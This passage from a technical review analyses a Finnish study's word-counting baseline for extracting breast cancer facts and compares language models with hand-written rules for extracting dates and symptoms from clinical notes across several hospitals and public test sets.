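| Adjuvant chemotherapy | 71 | 62.0 | 97.2 | 90.4 |
| Adjuvant radiotherapy | 75 | 88.0 | 94.7 | 89.2 |
| Adjuvant hormone therapy | 72 | 66.7 | 95.8 | 85.6 |
| Adjuvant anti-HER2 therapy | 73 | 17.8 | 100 | 88.9 |

Because the baseline only counts how often each permitted answer occurs, it ignores both the question and the 2015 limit. This hardly affects its accuracy on some questions, such as the lymph node result. Pathologists write that result as a fraction such as 0/5, and few other things in a breast cancer record look like that. The same result also tends to appear in several fields, which raises the right answer's count. The baseline got 90.1% of these fractions right, more than any of the six models with 8 billion parameters or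 fewer. Llama-3.1-8B scored 74.6% and Qwen3-4B 70.4%.

The high scores on subtype and N classification are harder to interpret. Ductal cancer is by far the most common subtype, so a program that answered "ductal" for every patient would score well without finding anything. The same goes for "N0", which means no spread to the lymph nodes. The paper gives neither the distribution of the reference answers nor the score that the most common answer would have earned on each question. The lack of this comparison matters even more for the questions on which counting did badly.

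### A program that seems to answer "yes" every time

Eight of the 21 questions take "yes" or "no" as an answer, and six of these also allow "unknown". The baseline's scores on the eight questions range from 0% to 88%. A method that gave every patient the same answer would produce such extremes, unlike random guessing, because its score on each question would be the share of patients for whom that answer was right.

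This behaviour is inferred from the baseline's scores, and Saukkoriipi and colleagues do not describe it themselves. Treatment figures from other countries offer a rough check. *Small Triple-Negative and HER2-Positive Early Breast Cancer* gives figures for 235,368 French patients who had surgery between 2010 and 2018, and *Incidence and risk factors of hypothyroidism after treatment for early breast cancer* gives them for 21,268 Swedish patients diagnosed between 2006 and 2012. The table compares these figures with the share of Finnish patients for whom "yes" would be correct, first assuming that the baseline always answered "yes" and then that it always answered "no".

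| | If always "yes" (%) | If always "no" (%) | France (%) | Sweden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neoadjuvant therapy | 4.0 | 96.0 | 7.4 (chemotherapy only) | – |
| Triple-negative | 16.7 | at most 83.3 | 9.5 | – |
| Adjuvant chemotherapy | 62.0 | at most 38.0 | 31.7 | 31.8 |
| Adjuvant radiotherapy | 88.0 | at most 12.0 | – | 67.7 |
| Hormone therapy | 66.7 | at most 33.3 | 70.4 | 70.3 |
| Adjuvant anti-HER2 therapy | 17.8 | at most 82.2 | 8.4 | – |

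"Always yes" fits well for neoadjuvant and hormone therapy and tolerably for most of the other treatments. "Always no" would mean that 96% of the Finnish patients had drug treatment before surgery and no more than 12% had radiotherapy after it, which is not believable. For adjuvant chemotherapy, however, "always no" comes closer, because "always yes" gives a share of 62%, about twice the French and Swedish figures. The Finnish group is small and selected, so it may contain more patients who needed chemotherapy, or the program may have replied "no" for some patients. Overall, "yes" for nearly everyone is still the only simple explanation that fits the scores.

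The result is also odd because the paper's procedure, if it truly counts substrings, should have favoured "no" in either English or Finnish. In the six-line record, "no" won partly because its two letters appear inside "carcinoma". The Finnish word *karsinooma* also contains them and appears repeatedly in the paper's sample reports. If the program searched for Finnish answers instead, "no" would be *ei*, which is part of *leikkaus*, the word for an operation.

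The program must differ from its description in some way. The paper describes it as substring matching in the methods section but as regular-expression matching in the captions of the results tables, and whole-word patterns would at least ignore *karsinooma*. If neither answer then occurred in a record, the two would tie at zero. The paper does not describe how the program resolved ties. "Yes" comes first in the supplement's list of answers, so a program that took the first answer in a tie would return "yes" for almost every patient. That would explain the scores, but only the code could confirm it.

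If the inference is right, the reference answers on neoadjuvant therapy were "yes" for three patients and "no" for 72. A program that always answered "no", without reading the record, would have scored 96% instead of 4%. That would have been its best result, even though this question looks like the clearest failure of word matching on time.

The 0% on metastasis has a similar explanation. "Yes" was apparently never the reference answer, so the question only tested whether a method could tell "no" from "unknown". That is hard under the study's definition, which calls for "unknown" when the record does not show confirmed distant spread. A reader without that definition would reasonably answer "no" for a patient whose record never mentions metastases. The standard prompt left the definitions out, and Llama-3.3-70B got 22 of the 78 patients wrong, more than on any other question. Many of those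 errors may be disagreements over which label to use rather than over whether the patient had metastases.

### Digits in dates and English words in Finnish notes

On four questions that ask for a number, the baseline got only 14 of 204 answers right: 4.8% of tumour diameters, 3.9% of Ki-67 values, 11.1% of oestrogen receptor percentages and 8.7% of progesterone receptor percentages. As in the six-line record, digits in dates are the likely cause. The timestamp "2020-01-01 12:12:12" contains five ones, five twos and four zeros, so a substring count will nearly always return a single digit, regardless of the measured value.

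The oestrogen result fits this. A program that returned "0" for every patient would be right for those whose tumours had no oestrogen receptors, and five out of 45 is a plausible number of such tumours. A program could do better without any knowledge of time, since even a simple pattern can skip the timestamps.

The question about invasiveness has two answers, "invasive" and "DCIS" (ductal carcinoma in situ, a cancer still confined to the milk ducts). Finnish pathologists also use the abbreviation DCIS, so a search for it works. But their word for "invasive" is *invasiivinen*, which does not contain the English string. If the program searched for the English words listed in the supplement, it would hardly ever find "invasive" and would return "DCIS" for almost everyone, even though most of the cancers were invasive.

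The numbers closely support this. The baseline was right for 13 of 85 patients. If those 13 were the patients with DCIS, the other 72 had invasive cancer, which is close to the 71 patients covered by the question about the subtype of invasive cancer. Searching for "invasiiv" could have changed the result completely, and even answering "invasive" for every patient would have scored about 85%.

Language does not explain all the results. The sample reports give tumour grade as "gradus 1", which does not contain the English "Grade 1", yet counting answer words got 59.5% of grades right. Either the real records use both forms or the program handled this question in a way the paper does not describe.

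On five questions, the baseline did considerably worse than a program that ignored the record and gave one fixed answer to each question would have done. The fixed answers would be "invasive", no neoadjuvant therapy, and whichever of "no" and "unknown" was more common for metastasis, triple-negative cancer and anti-HER2 therapy. If the baseline had given these answers and its other 16 scores had stayed the same, its total would have been between 57.5% and 63.5%, depending on how many reference answers were "unknown".

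### How much of the gap is about time

Multiplying each percentage by the number of patients gives the number of correct answers. The baseline answered 755 questions correctly and Llama-3.3-70B answered 1,579, a difference of 824 questions, or 49.5 percentage points. The 824 questions divide as follows.

| Questions | Extra correct answers by Llama-3.3-70B | Share of the gap | Likely fault in the baseline |
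|---|---|---|---|
| Eight with "yes" or "no" as an answer | 371 | 45% | Replied "yes" to nearly everyone |
| Four that ask for a measurement | 168 | 20% | Counted digits in dates |
| Invasive or DCIS | 72 | 9% | Searched for an English word |
| Year of first breast cancer | 81 | 10% | Chose the most frequent year |
| Seven others, such as side, grade and N classification | 132 | 16% | Unclear |

The first three rows account for 611 questions, about three quarters of the gap. A fault in the search terms, or in how the program chose between them, is enough to explain the low score on those questions. The program would have failed in the same way on records where each fact was stated in a single sentence and nothing had happened before 2015.

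The fourth row is the most convincing example of counting failing on a question about time. Counting returns the year that appears most often, which was the year of the first cancer for 81 of 168 patients. This should work for a patient with a single recent cancer, because diagnosis, surgery and drug treatment fill the record with that year's dates. It fails when the first cancer was long ago and the patient has since had years of check-ups or a second cancer. But some of the errors may come from patients who never had breast cancer, because the correct answer for them was "None", an English word that Finnish notes are unlikely to contain.

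The errors in the last row could also include failures on time. Counting got the side wrong for 27 patients, and for some of them it may have returned the side of an older cancer, as it does in the six-line record. Nobody can distinguish these cases from patients whose notes mention, say, a scan of the other breast without seeing the records.

Time may account for more than a quarter of the gap. Seven of the eight questions in the first row depend on dates or on combining results, and a repaired word counter would still fail on many of them, for the reasons the six-line record illustrates. The study cannot show how much more of the gap is due to time, because the baseline failed before it reached the difficult part of these questions. A fairer comparison would have used a small set of rules that looked up drug names, operation codes and their dates, but the study did not include one.

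### What the models' own scores show about time

The models' scores can be judged without the baseline by comparing them with the best score a fixed reply could get. The question of whether the first breast cancer was in or after 2015 suits this comparison because its answers seem fairly evenly split. If the baseline said "yes" to everyone, "yes" was right for 53% of the patients. Llama-3.1-70B scored 98.3% on this question, and Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B both scored 98.9%. No fixed reply could come near these scores, so the three models must have found the date of the first cancer and placed it on the correct side of the 2015 cutoff for nearly every patient.

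Several small models were much better at giving the year of a patient's first cancer than at telling whether it came in or after 2015. Gemma-3-4B gave the correct year for 88.1% of patients but answered the second question correctly for only 56.2%. The two figures were 85.1% and 55.1% for MedGemma-4B, and 94.6% and 70.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. The second question only requires comparing the year with 2015, so a hospital that had to use a model of this size would do better to ask it for the year and let ordinary software make the comparison.

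Scores vary more on the neoadjuvant question than on any other, from 4.7% to 98.7%. The lowest score is from a Finnish-adapted model that the researchers tested only on the shorter records. Among models tested on every record, Gemma-3-4B (9.3%) and Llama-3.1-8B (10.7%) scored lowest. Qwen3-30B scored highest, followed by Llama-3.1-70B (92.0%) and Llama-3.3-70B (89.3%). The paper gives the question as an example of how hard it is to combine information from different times.

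If only three of the 75 patients had neoadjuvant therapy, answering "no" for everyone would score 96%, higher than 13 of the 14 models. In that case, at most three of Llama-3.1-70B's six mistakes could be missed treatments, so it wrongly answered "yes" for at least three patients. Gemma-3-4B did so for at least 65. The small models probably counted any cancer drug, whether given before or after surgery, or did not know the term "neoadjuvant".

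Qwen3-30B made one mistake in 75, so it must have identified at least two of the three treated patients and rejected nearly all the others. This is a good result, but three patients are far too few to estimate recall, which a researcher needs to know when trying to find everyone who had neoadjuvant therapy.

Explaining the term might have helped the weaker models. The researchers report that adding their definitions to the prompt changed overall accuracy by no more than 1.6 points, but they do not give the effect on individual questions. For all nine models in that experiment, the reported accuracy is also identical, to the decimal, to that of the separate multiple-choice runs. Either both results come from the same runs or one column is a copy of the other, so the finding that definitions hardly matter is uncertain.

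Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered whether the cancer was triple-negative, which depends on three test results, for all 72 patients. Giving the same answer for every patient would have been right for at most 83% of them, so the model did use the record. Most patients were easy, however, because one positive test rules out triple-negative cancer and most breast cancers test positive for oestrogen receptors. The model had to establish that all three results were negative only for the dozen or so patients with a triple-negative tumour, and a doctor may have written "triple-negative" in some of those patients' notes.

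The study provides little evidence on whether the models can apply a time limit that is not part of the question. None of the other questions mentions 2015, and neither does the printed prompt. Yet six models, including Qwen3-4B, got the side of the cancer right for all 82 patients. Their perfect scores could mean that they received the limit and applied it correctly, or that the limit did not change the correct side for any of these patients, whether or not the models received it.

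The hardest questions for the strongest models concerned metastasis and tumour diameter rather than time. Llama-3.3-70B made 85 mistakes, 22 of them on metastasis and 13 on tumour diameter, compared with eight on neoadjuvant therapy and two on the 2015 question. Diameter was difficult for every model that read all the records, and the best of them, Qwen3-30B, scored 87.1%. A record can contain several diameters for one patient, from scans, biopsies and the operation, but the correct answer is the pathologist's measurement of the largest invasive tumour. Choosing the right diameter requires knowing what each measurement refers to, which is closer to combining information from several sentences than to working out dates.

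### Longer records

The researchers also sorted the questions into four equal groups by the length of the record. Records in the shortest group had between 1,420 and 5,808 tokens, and those in the longest had between 11,635 and 26,739.

| Model | Shortest quarter (%) | Second (%) | Third (%) | Longest quarter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 96.3 | 95.2 | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96.4 | 94.9 | 95.8 | 93.8 |
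| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 96.9 | 95.5 | 93.9 | 91.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.3 | 56.1 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.9 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 76.2 |
| Llama-Poro-2-70B (Finnish) | 92.6 | 89.1 | 72.4 | 6.2 |

Most of the strong models lost only a few points. Each group has 416 questions, so the drop for Llama-3.1-70B amounts to about 11 more mistakes. All three DeepSeek models that write out their reasoning did steadily worse as records got longer. The Finnish model's score collapsed because nearly all the records in the last two groups are too long for its context window.

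Gemma-3-4B and MedGemma-4B did better on longer records, but the extra text is unlikely to have made the questions easier. As Saukkoriipi and colleagues point out, the length groups contain different patients with different questions. Patients without cancer probably have short records, and the few questions that apply to them include the one about 2015, on which both models did badly. Such differences between groups could also make a strong model's decline on longer records look larger or smaller than it is. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to lengthen the same record and ask the same question again.

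Even the longest of these records is short by hospital standards. *Call me Dr Ishmael* reports that the notes available to American emergency doctors when a patient arrived in 2022 had a median length of 58,662 words, or 98,308 tokens. That is more than thirty times as many words as in the median Finnish record. The Finnish data authority had also done a good part of the searching already by selecting the breast cancer material, so the models read complete files only in the sense that nobody selected passages for each question. The losses in the table may not stay small in records four or ten times as long.

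### One region, one disease and a list of answers

All the patients came from one region, and all the questions were about breast cancer, which pathologists report in a fairly standard form. Most of the 21 questions are about items that such a report normally includes. Notes on heart failure or depression have no comparable standard form, so a model that reads a Finnish pathology report correctly may do worse on several pages of a psychiatrist's prose.

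Saukkoriipi and colleagues acknowledge that listing the permitted answers in the prompt may have influenced the replies. The list also makes the task easier than much of the extraction that researchers need. A model choosing between "yes" and "no" can be right about neoadjuvant therapy without knowing when the treatment began or which operation followed it, so its score of 98.7% is little evidence that it could extract those details.

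The records had separate dated fields for cancer drugs and for operations, so the order of treatments did not have to come from free text either. For many patients, the question about neoadjuvant therapy could be answered by finding two dated entries in a long document and seeing which was earlier. In a hospital that keeps such fields, a short program could make the same comparison. Language models are most useful when the drug, the operation or the date appears only in a doctor's narrative, and the study does not report how often that happened.

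## Hand-written extraction rules against language models in other hospitals' notes

The Finnish baseline counted answer words, which is the weakest kind of rule, so beating it is little evidence of how models compare with rules in general. Researchers elsewhere have compared language models with rules that doctors or programmers wrote for one task after studying the notes. The models' lead over these rules was usually much smaller, and in some comparisons the rules did better. The models were clearly better at reading dates that doctors word in many different ways, but had little or no advantage when they had to choose between conflicting dates in several documents.

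### The year a patient's diabetes began

The risk of complications rises the longer a patient has had diabetes, but the coded part of the record often lacks the date of diagnosis. In *Large language and rule-based models for diabetes diagnosis date extraction*, Jolivet, Degardin and colleagues (2026) looked for that date in French notes from the Paris public hospitals. They labelled 600 notes of patients with type 1 diabetes and 100 of patients with type 2. They used 400 of the type 1 notes for development, and the other 200 and all the type 2 notes for testing. They counted an answer as correct if it fell within one year of the reference answer.

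The rules ran on ContextualMatcher, a tool that searches for a pattern together with the words around it. The five language models were Llama-3.1-8B (2024), Qwen3-8B (2025), MedGemma-27B (2025) and two Ministral models (2025) with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The table gives F1 scores.

| Test | Best rules | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Relative dates only | 0.82 | 1.00 |
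| Type 2 diabetes | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The relative dates are expressions such as "diabetic for twelve years". The rules scored 0.82 on these, so they can do the arithmetic. They probably lost points on phrases that nobody had written a pattern for. The one-year allowance helps both methods here, because "twelve years" is usually a rounded figure.

The best model, MedGemma-27B, scored eight points higher overall than the rules. Jolivet and colleagues call this gain modest, but it closed more than half of the 14-point gap between the rules and a perfect score. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals (0.91 to 0.96 for MedGemma-27B and 0.82 to 0.90 for the rules) do not overlap. Qwen3-8B, with less than a third of MedGemma's parameters, scored 0.93 when it wrote out its reasoning first. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not reliably help.

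Both methods scored slightly higher on type 2 diabetes, although the researchers had developed the rules and the prompts only on type 1 notes. Rules written for one disease can therefore work for a closely related one, at least within the same hospital group.

The rules also needed far less computing. They took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per note on ordinary processors, while the models took 0.2 to 2 seconds on two A100 graphics cards. For a million notes, that is three to six hours for the rules and between two days and three weeks for the models. The difference matters for a hospital that wants to reprocess its whole archive every month, but not for one that needs the date for a few thousand patients.

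### One date from several documents

The Paris test took each answer from a single note. In *Development of a model to extract diabetes type and year of diagnosis*, Sanjaya (2026) looked for the same fact at a Dutch hospital group, but sought one answer per patient from up to three kinds of document: a summary page, visit notes and letters from general practitioners.

The documents often disagreed. More than half of the diagnosis dates on the summary pages fell in 2015 or 2016, because the hospital had changed its record system then. Staff had also entered 1900 for many patients whose year of diagnosis they did not know. Even an accurate year could refer to an event other than the diagnosis. In one anonymised example, an entry dated 1986 reads "Diabetes mellitus type X, since 1995 insulin pump therapy", where 1995 is the year the pump treatment began.

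Sanjaya compared Llama-3.1-8B (2024) with a hybrid system. The hybrid used MedRoBERTa.nl, a small Dutch medical language model that Sanjaya trained to tag the relevant words, and then applied hand-written rules to the dates. The hybrid gave the exact year for 83.6% of patients, against 60.1% for Llama. On average, the hybrid's answers were off by 1.2 years and Llama's by 6.6. The hybrid's score covers 536 patients and Llama's 576, because the hybrid sometimes gave no year. If those 40 missing answers were counted as wrong, the hybrid would still score about 78%.

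Llama did much better when given only the general practitioners' letters, with 78.6% correct. Those letters list each condition beside its date, which leaves fewer dates to choose from. Only 182 patients had such letters, and they may have been easier cases, but the gain is large enough to suggest that the extra documents made the answers less accurate. The prompt included instructions to take the earliest year that fitted a diagnosis and to ignore 1900, but no warning about the false dates from 2015 and 2016, which a person who knew the hospital's history would have discounted.

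When a language model extracts the wrong date, it is usually far from the correct one. *Can open source large language models be used for tumor documentation* (2025) tested models on the date of first diagnosis in German urologists' notes. Mistral NeMo 12B (2024) got 92% right. When the models gave a wrong date, the median error was 1,520 days, or more than four years. Such a large error suggests that the model picked the date of a different event, such as a later operation or check-up.

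In the German study, a language model first found the diagnosis, and the rule then took the date on the same line. Several models, including LeoLM 7B and the medical model BioMistral, did worse than this rule. In notes that list each diagnosis beside its date, a model has to be fairly good to be worth using for the date.

### Age at diagnosis in Crohn's disease

*Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing* (Schmidt, Ibing and colleagues, 2026) uses the notes of 584 patients with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. One of its two tasks was to find each patient's age at diagnosis. Doctors usually gave the year of diagnosis, sometimes the age, and occasionally how long the patient had had the disease. The rules had patterns for all three and converted years and durations into ages. The language model was a November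 2023 version of GPT-4.

On 80 single notes, GPT-4 had a recall of 1.00 and the rules had a recall of 0.78, while both had a precision of 0.87. This fits the Paris result, since the rules' main fault was missing dates written in forms that their patterns did not cover.

For whole patients, the scores look contradictory at first. GPT-4's recall was still 1.00, but its precision fell to 0.59, while the rules had a recall of 0.73 and a precision of 0.70. All 458 patients in this test had a reference age, so each answer was correct, wrong or missing. The published scores imply roughly these shares:

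| Answer for the patient | Rules (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct to within one year | 56 | 59 |
| Wrong | 24 | 41 |
| Missing | 21 | 0 |

GPT-4 was right for only slightly more patients than the rules were. Its recall was perfect because it gave an age for every patient, even when that age was wrong. A missing value is usually less harmful to a researcher than a wrong one, because it is visible and someone can look it up. By that standard, the rules were arguably the better choice, despite their lower F1 (0.71 against 0.74).

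Part of the drop comes from how the methods were tested. The people who set the reference ages had read the full record, but the methods had no colonoscopy or pathology reports, so some patients' notes may not have contained the answer. The way of combining notes may also have hurt GPT-4. When a patient's notes gave different ages, the rule system took the earliest. If the researchers did the same with GPT-4's answers, a single age that was too low would make the patient's result wrong. Patients had 85 notes each on average, so a method that gives an age for more of them would have more chances to make this error.

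The other task was to detect complications, such as a narrowed bowel or an abnormal passage between organs (a fistula). On single notes, the two methods performed about equally, with an F1 of 0.92 for the rules and 0.90 for GPT-4. For whole patients, both scores fell, to 0.58 for the rules and 0.66 for GPT-4. The programs had to identify whether the patient had complications on joining the study, and human reviewers also made mistakes with this time limit. When Schmidt and colleagues rechecked some apparent misses, they found patients whose complications had probably come later, so the programs had correctly answered "no" and the reference answer was wrong.

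### Symptoms, vaccinations and side effects

In a Japanese study, the same rules did very well on some items and failed almost completely on others. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* (Yoshihara, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) used notes from five clinics on patients with fever or a suspected infection. Doctors read 622 notes and turned the wording they found into regular expressions. The researchers then compared these rules with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 (2024) on 151 other notes. Each model received 18 worked examples in its prompt. The table shows F1 for six of the nine groups of items, and the average of all nine.

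| Item | Rules | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 27B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue, muscle and joint pain | 0.926 | 0.744 | 0.863 | 0.945 |
| Respiratory symptoms | 0.892 | 0.672 | 0.925 | 0.936 |
| Body temperature | 0.855 | 0.671 | 0.864 | 0.899 |
| Gastrointestinal symptoms | 0.746 | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.894 |
| Vaccination | 0.437 | 0.327 | 0.699 | 0.755 |
| Onset date | 0.168 | 0.827 | 0.923 | 0.895 |
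| Average of all nine | 0.685 | 0.613 | 0.863 | 0.875 |

For fatigue, cough and temperature, the rules were close to the best models, because doctors describe these in much the same words. Even the smallest model, which did worse than the rules on most symptoms, did far better on the date symptoms began, because a doctor may give it in relative terms such as "yesterday morning".

The score of 0.168 probably understates how well rules can extract dates. It covers both the calendar date and the doctor's original phrase, and each had to match the reference exactly, so a rule that copied one character too many got no credit. The Paris rules reached 0.82 on relative dates, but that score allowed errors of up to a year, which is too loose for recent symptoms such as a fever that began a few days earlier.

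The researchers also fine-tuned the Gemma models, training them further on labelled examples. With 500 training notes, the larger Gemma averaged 0.906. Many of the remaining errors came from lists with a single denial at the end, such as "Diarrhea, nausea negative". Here "negative" may apply to both symptoms or only to nausea, and even the doctors might disagree.

The results were closer for side effects of cancer drugs. In *Automated extraction of fluoropyrimidine treatment and treatment-related toxicities from clinical notes*, Wu, Kreider and colleagues (2026) searched 236 notes from Pittsburgh for mentions of fluoropyrimidines, a family of chemotherapy drugs, and of heart problems and skin treatments linked to them. Their rules combined lists of terms from clinical experts with patterns for negation, uncertainty and past events. Llama-3.1-8B (2024) with a plain prompt had an average F1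 of 0.854 on the side effects, below the rules' 0.904. Its score rose to 0.965 after the researchers added corrected examples of its mistakes on the training notes, with reasoning, to the prompt.

The plain prompt worked much like a rule. For heart failure, it listed words such as "bilateral leg edema" (swelling of both legs) and told the model to answer "yes" if they appeared in the sentence. The model answered "no" to "bilateral lower extremity edema", which means the same thing, until an example explaining the match was added to the prompt. The rules scored higher on heart failure than even the improved prompt, 0.967 against 0.889, but they found only 65% of the mentions of creams and lotions for sore hands and feet.

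This study provides little evidence about answers that depend on time or on several sentences. The experts labelled one sentence at a time, mostly by the presence of key terms, and nobody checked whether the heart problem began after the drug. The rules' score may also be slightly too high. Wu and colleagues describe one set of rules, written from 80% of the notes, but they averaged the results over five different splits of the data. If the rules stayed the same throughout, the test notes in most splits included some that the rule writers had already seen.

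### Patients' own notes and a rare disease

Rules outperformed a language model most clearly in an Austrian programme in which people with diabetes send short messages to their care team. *Privacy-preserving augmentation of structured telehealth activity data in diabetes patients* (Wiesmüller, Kreiner and colleagues, 2026) compares regular expressions with Mistral-7B (2024) for extracting physical activity from these messages. On 1,000 test messages, the rules had an F1 of 0.96 for the type of activity and 0.92 for its duration, compared with 0.74 and 0.67 for Mistral.

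Most of the difference came from false positives. Mistral reported a distance for 84 messages that contained none, while the rules did so for two. It returned "cycling" for a message that gave only a distance and a time, although the prompt limited extraction to activities the patient had named. It also made errors when numbers were written with a stray space. It extracted 673 from "6, 73 Km" and treated both 4.8 and 318 in "4, 8 km, 318 hm" as distances, although "hm" stands for metres climbed. These patients write numbers in a consistent format, nearly always with the unit beside them, which suits a regular expression.

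A second task combined each message with the activities the patient had already entered in a form. The program had to decide whether a message described a new activity, corrected an existing entry or repeated it. A word like "yesterday" could move an entry to another day. The rules scored 0.73 and Mistral 0.37. Agreement between the human annotators was 0.52 by the same measure, which means that many of the reference answers were debatable. The rules covered only the obvious cases, which may be why they matched the final answers better than the annotators matched one another.

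The researchers could not send real patients' messages to an outside company, so they tested the much larger GPT-4.1 (2025) on 100 synthetic ones. It still did worse than the rules at deciding whether a message was about physical activity, with an F1 of 0.68. The published F1 for the rules is 0.99, but two columns seem to be swapped in the underlying counts, and the corrected figure would be about 0.97. GPT-4.1 was at a disadvantage because the researchers had written the prompts for Mistral. Five of the six activities it missed were housework or gardening, which the annotators counted as exercise but the prompt's examples did not mention. Defining physical activity in the prompt might have prevented most of those errors.

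Wiesmüller and colleagues point to an earlier comparison by Patra and colleagues, in which rules also did better at finding social support and isolation in psychiatric notes. In *Comparison of rule- and large language model-based phenotype extraction from clinical notes*, Kaster, Hillis and colleagues (2025) built one rule-based system and three based on language models to find signs of neurofibromatosis type 1, a rare genetic disorder that affects several organs. After the researchers had refined all four, the rule-based system had the highest F1 score, first on one specialist's notes and then on a second specialist's.

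### The work of writing rules and moving them

Rules usually take much longer to write than prompts. Schmidt and colleagues estimate that the rules for complications took two months of full-time work and the rules for age at diagnosis another two weeks, while the GPT-4 prompt took about a day. For a question about dates, the two weeks are the fairer figure, although the team was building on software it already had. In Austria, people who knew the messages well had to write 54 patterns for types of activity alone. The prompts took far less time, but Mistral's answers were often badly formatted and had to be cleaned up.

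After a day's work on a prompt, someone still has to label notes by hand to find out whether it works, as people did in New York for both methods. The improved prompt in Pittsburgh and the fine-tuned model in Japan also needed labelled notes for development. Language models therefore save most of the time spent writing patterns, but people still have to do nearly all the checking.

Some rule systems need human work for every new search. Culhane's program sorts each mention of a condition by comparing the words around it with a library of phrases, and a person has to classify whatever the library does not cover. Including that work, a search took 37.5 seconds per patient on average, compared with 63.4 seconds for looking up one condition by hand. Because the labels for current and past illness were inconsistent when admissions were close together, the program's accuracy test left out everyone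 with more than one hospital admission, the patients for whom restricting a search to a certain period matters most.

Rules can lose accuracy when the author of the notes changes, even within one specialty. When Kaster and colleagues first applied their systems unchanged to the second specialist's notes, performance fell by 8.8% for the rules and by 4.4% to 5.1% for the language models. The researchers then refined the systems again for the second doctor's vocabulary. A hospital with hundreds of doctors could not easily do this for each one.

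A fine-tuned model can also do poorly on another hospital's notes. In *Comparison of Large Language Models Versus Traditional Information Extraction Methods* (2024), researchers trained a model mainly on Minnesota notes about long COVID and compared it with BioMedICUS, a rule-based system that looks up symptoms in the UMLS thesaurus. The two performed similarly on other long COVID notes from Minnesota. On Mayo Clinic notes about acute COVID, the model missed 54% of the mentions of fever, while BioMedICUS missed 28%. For chest pain, the model missed 88% and BioMedICUS missed 55%.

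The Mayo notes came from only ten patients, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Still, the result is the reverse of Kaster's, probably because the model had adapted closely to one set of notes while BioMedICUS relied on a general dictionary. Close adaptation to local notes, whether through hand-written patterns or training, seems to make a system work less well on notes from elsewhere.

### Why the results differ

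Variation in wording is the best-supported explanation for why the gap between rules and models differs so much. In the Japanese study, the gap between rules and Claude ranged from two points for fatigue to 73 for onset date, even though the notes, rule writers and models were the same for every item. The Austrian messages also fit this explanation, since the rules were perfect on heart rate, which patients nearly always wrote as two numbers followed by "Puls". Anyone choosing a method can easily check how much the wording varies by reading a hundred notes and listing the different ways doctors express the fact.

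The rules won some comparisons because the models were small. Mistral-7B lost to the rules in Austria, and Llama-3.1-8B lost in the Netherlands and, when given a plain prompt, in Pittsburgh. In Japan, Gemma's average score rose from 0.613 with the small version to 0.863 with the large one. But Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size as the models that lost, beat the rules in Paris, perhaps because it is newer and wrote out its reasoning. The rules may not beat current models as they beat these older ones, but they are more likely to keep their advantage in speed.

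Comparing rules that took months to write with a prompt that took a day measures the effort as well as the method. Nearly all the rules came from people who had studied notes from the same hospital, or even the same doctor, as the test notes, whereas most of the models got a short prompt. When Wu and colleagues also gave Llama the training notes, it gained 11 points and overtook the rules.

The smaller differences could be due to chance because the test sets were small. Wu and colleagues had between 8 and 25 examples of each item, and the confidence intervals for the rules (0.856 to 0.951) and the plain prompt (0.800 to 0.908) overlap by about half their width. The two-point difference on Crohn's complications in single notes is also too small to interpret. The difference between 84 false distances and two is too large to be due to chance, as is the difference on onset dates in Japan.

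How well language models do against rules seems to depend less on whether a question involves time than on how many dates could be the answer. Models did better than rules at extracting a date from a single note in Paris, New York and Japan. When the answer had to come from all of a patient's documents, GPT-4's lead in New York nearly disappeared, and Llama did much worse than the hybrid system in the Netherlands. This evidence is only suggestive, because both models are old and the New York reference answers drew on reports that GPT-4 was not given.

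Both methods make some errors about time even when the information is in one sentence. In the COVID comparison, both BioMedICUS and the fine-tuned model treated diarrhoea as absent when the sentence ended with "resolved", although the patient had had it. None of these comparisons scored answers about the order of two treatments, such as chemotherapy before surgery, so they don't show whether well-made rules or a language model would answer the neoadjuvant question more reliably.

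## Public test sets for time limits, event order and timelines

Hospitals can rarely share patient notes, so the researchers in Paris, New York and Japan each tested their methods on text that other groups cannot use. A public test set gives every group the same notes, questions and reference answers. The best-known set with time limits dates from 2018. GPT-4 did no better on its time-limited questions than the winning hand-written rules. Language models made many more mistakes on newer sets, which test the order of events and the dates of planned examinations.

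### Thirteen criteria for a clinical trial

In 2018, the National NLP Clinical Challenges (n2c2), a series of contests in analysing clinical text organised at Harvard Medical School, gave teams the notes of 288 patients with diabetes from two Boston hospitals. Programs had to decide which of 13 criteria for entering a clinical trial each patient met. *Cohort selection for clinical trials* (2019), the organisers' paper, reports that the criteria came from existing trials and that some require temporal reasoning and inference. Teams developed their programs on the notes of 202 patients, and the organisers scored the programs on the other 86.

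Three criteria have an explicit time limit, counted back from the patient's latest note.

| Criterion | Test patients who met it |
|---|---|
| Took a dietary supplement (other than vitamin D) in the past two months | 44 of 86 |
| Had a heart attack in the past six months | 8 of 86 |
| Had ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in the past year | 0 of 86 |

The ketoacidosis criterion tests almost nothing, because a program that always answers "no" gets all 86 patients right. A few other criteria depend on time less explicitly. For example, one is about current drinking, and another is partly about whether the patient now has chest pain from heart disease. *Cohort Selection for Clinical Trials From Longitudinal Patient Records*, which describes a system built in Cardiff, classes five of the 13 criteria as time-dependent.

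The contest ranked teams by the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met", each pooled over all patients and criteria. The top ten of the 47 teams all used rules, alone or combined with machine learning. Oleynik, Kugic and colleagues (2019) won with rules that scored 0.910, described in *Evaluating shallow and deep learning strategies for the 2018 n2c2 shared task*. A baseline that ignored the notes and gave every patient the most common answer to each criterion scored 0.761. A neural network that the winning team trained on the 202 development patients scored 0.736, below that baseline.

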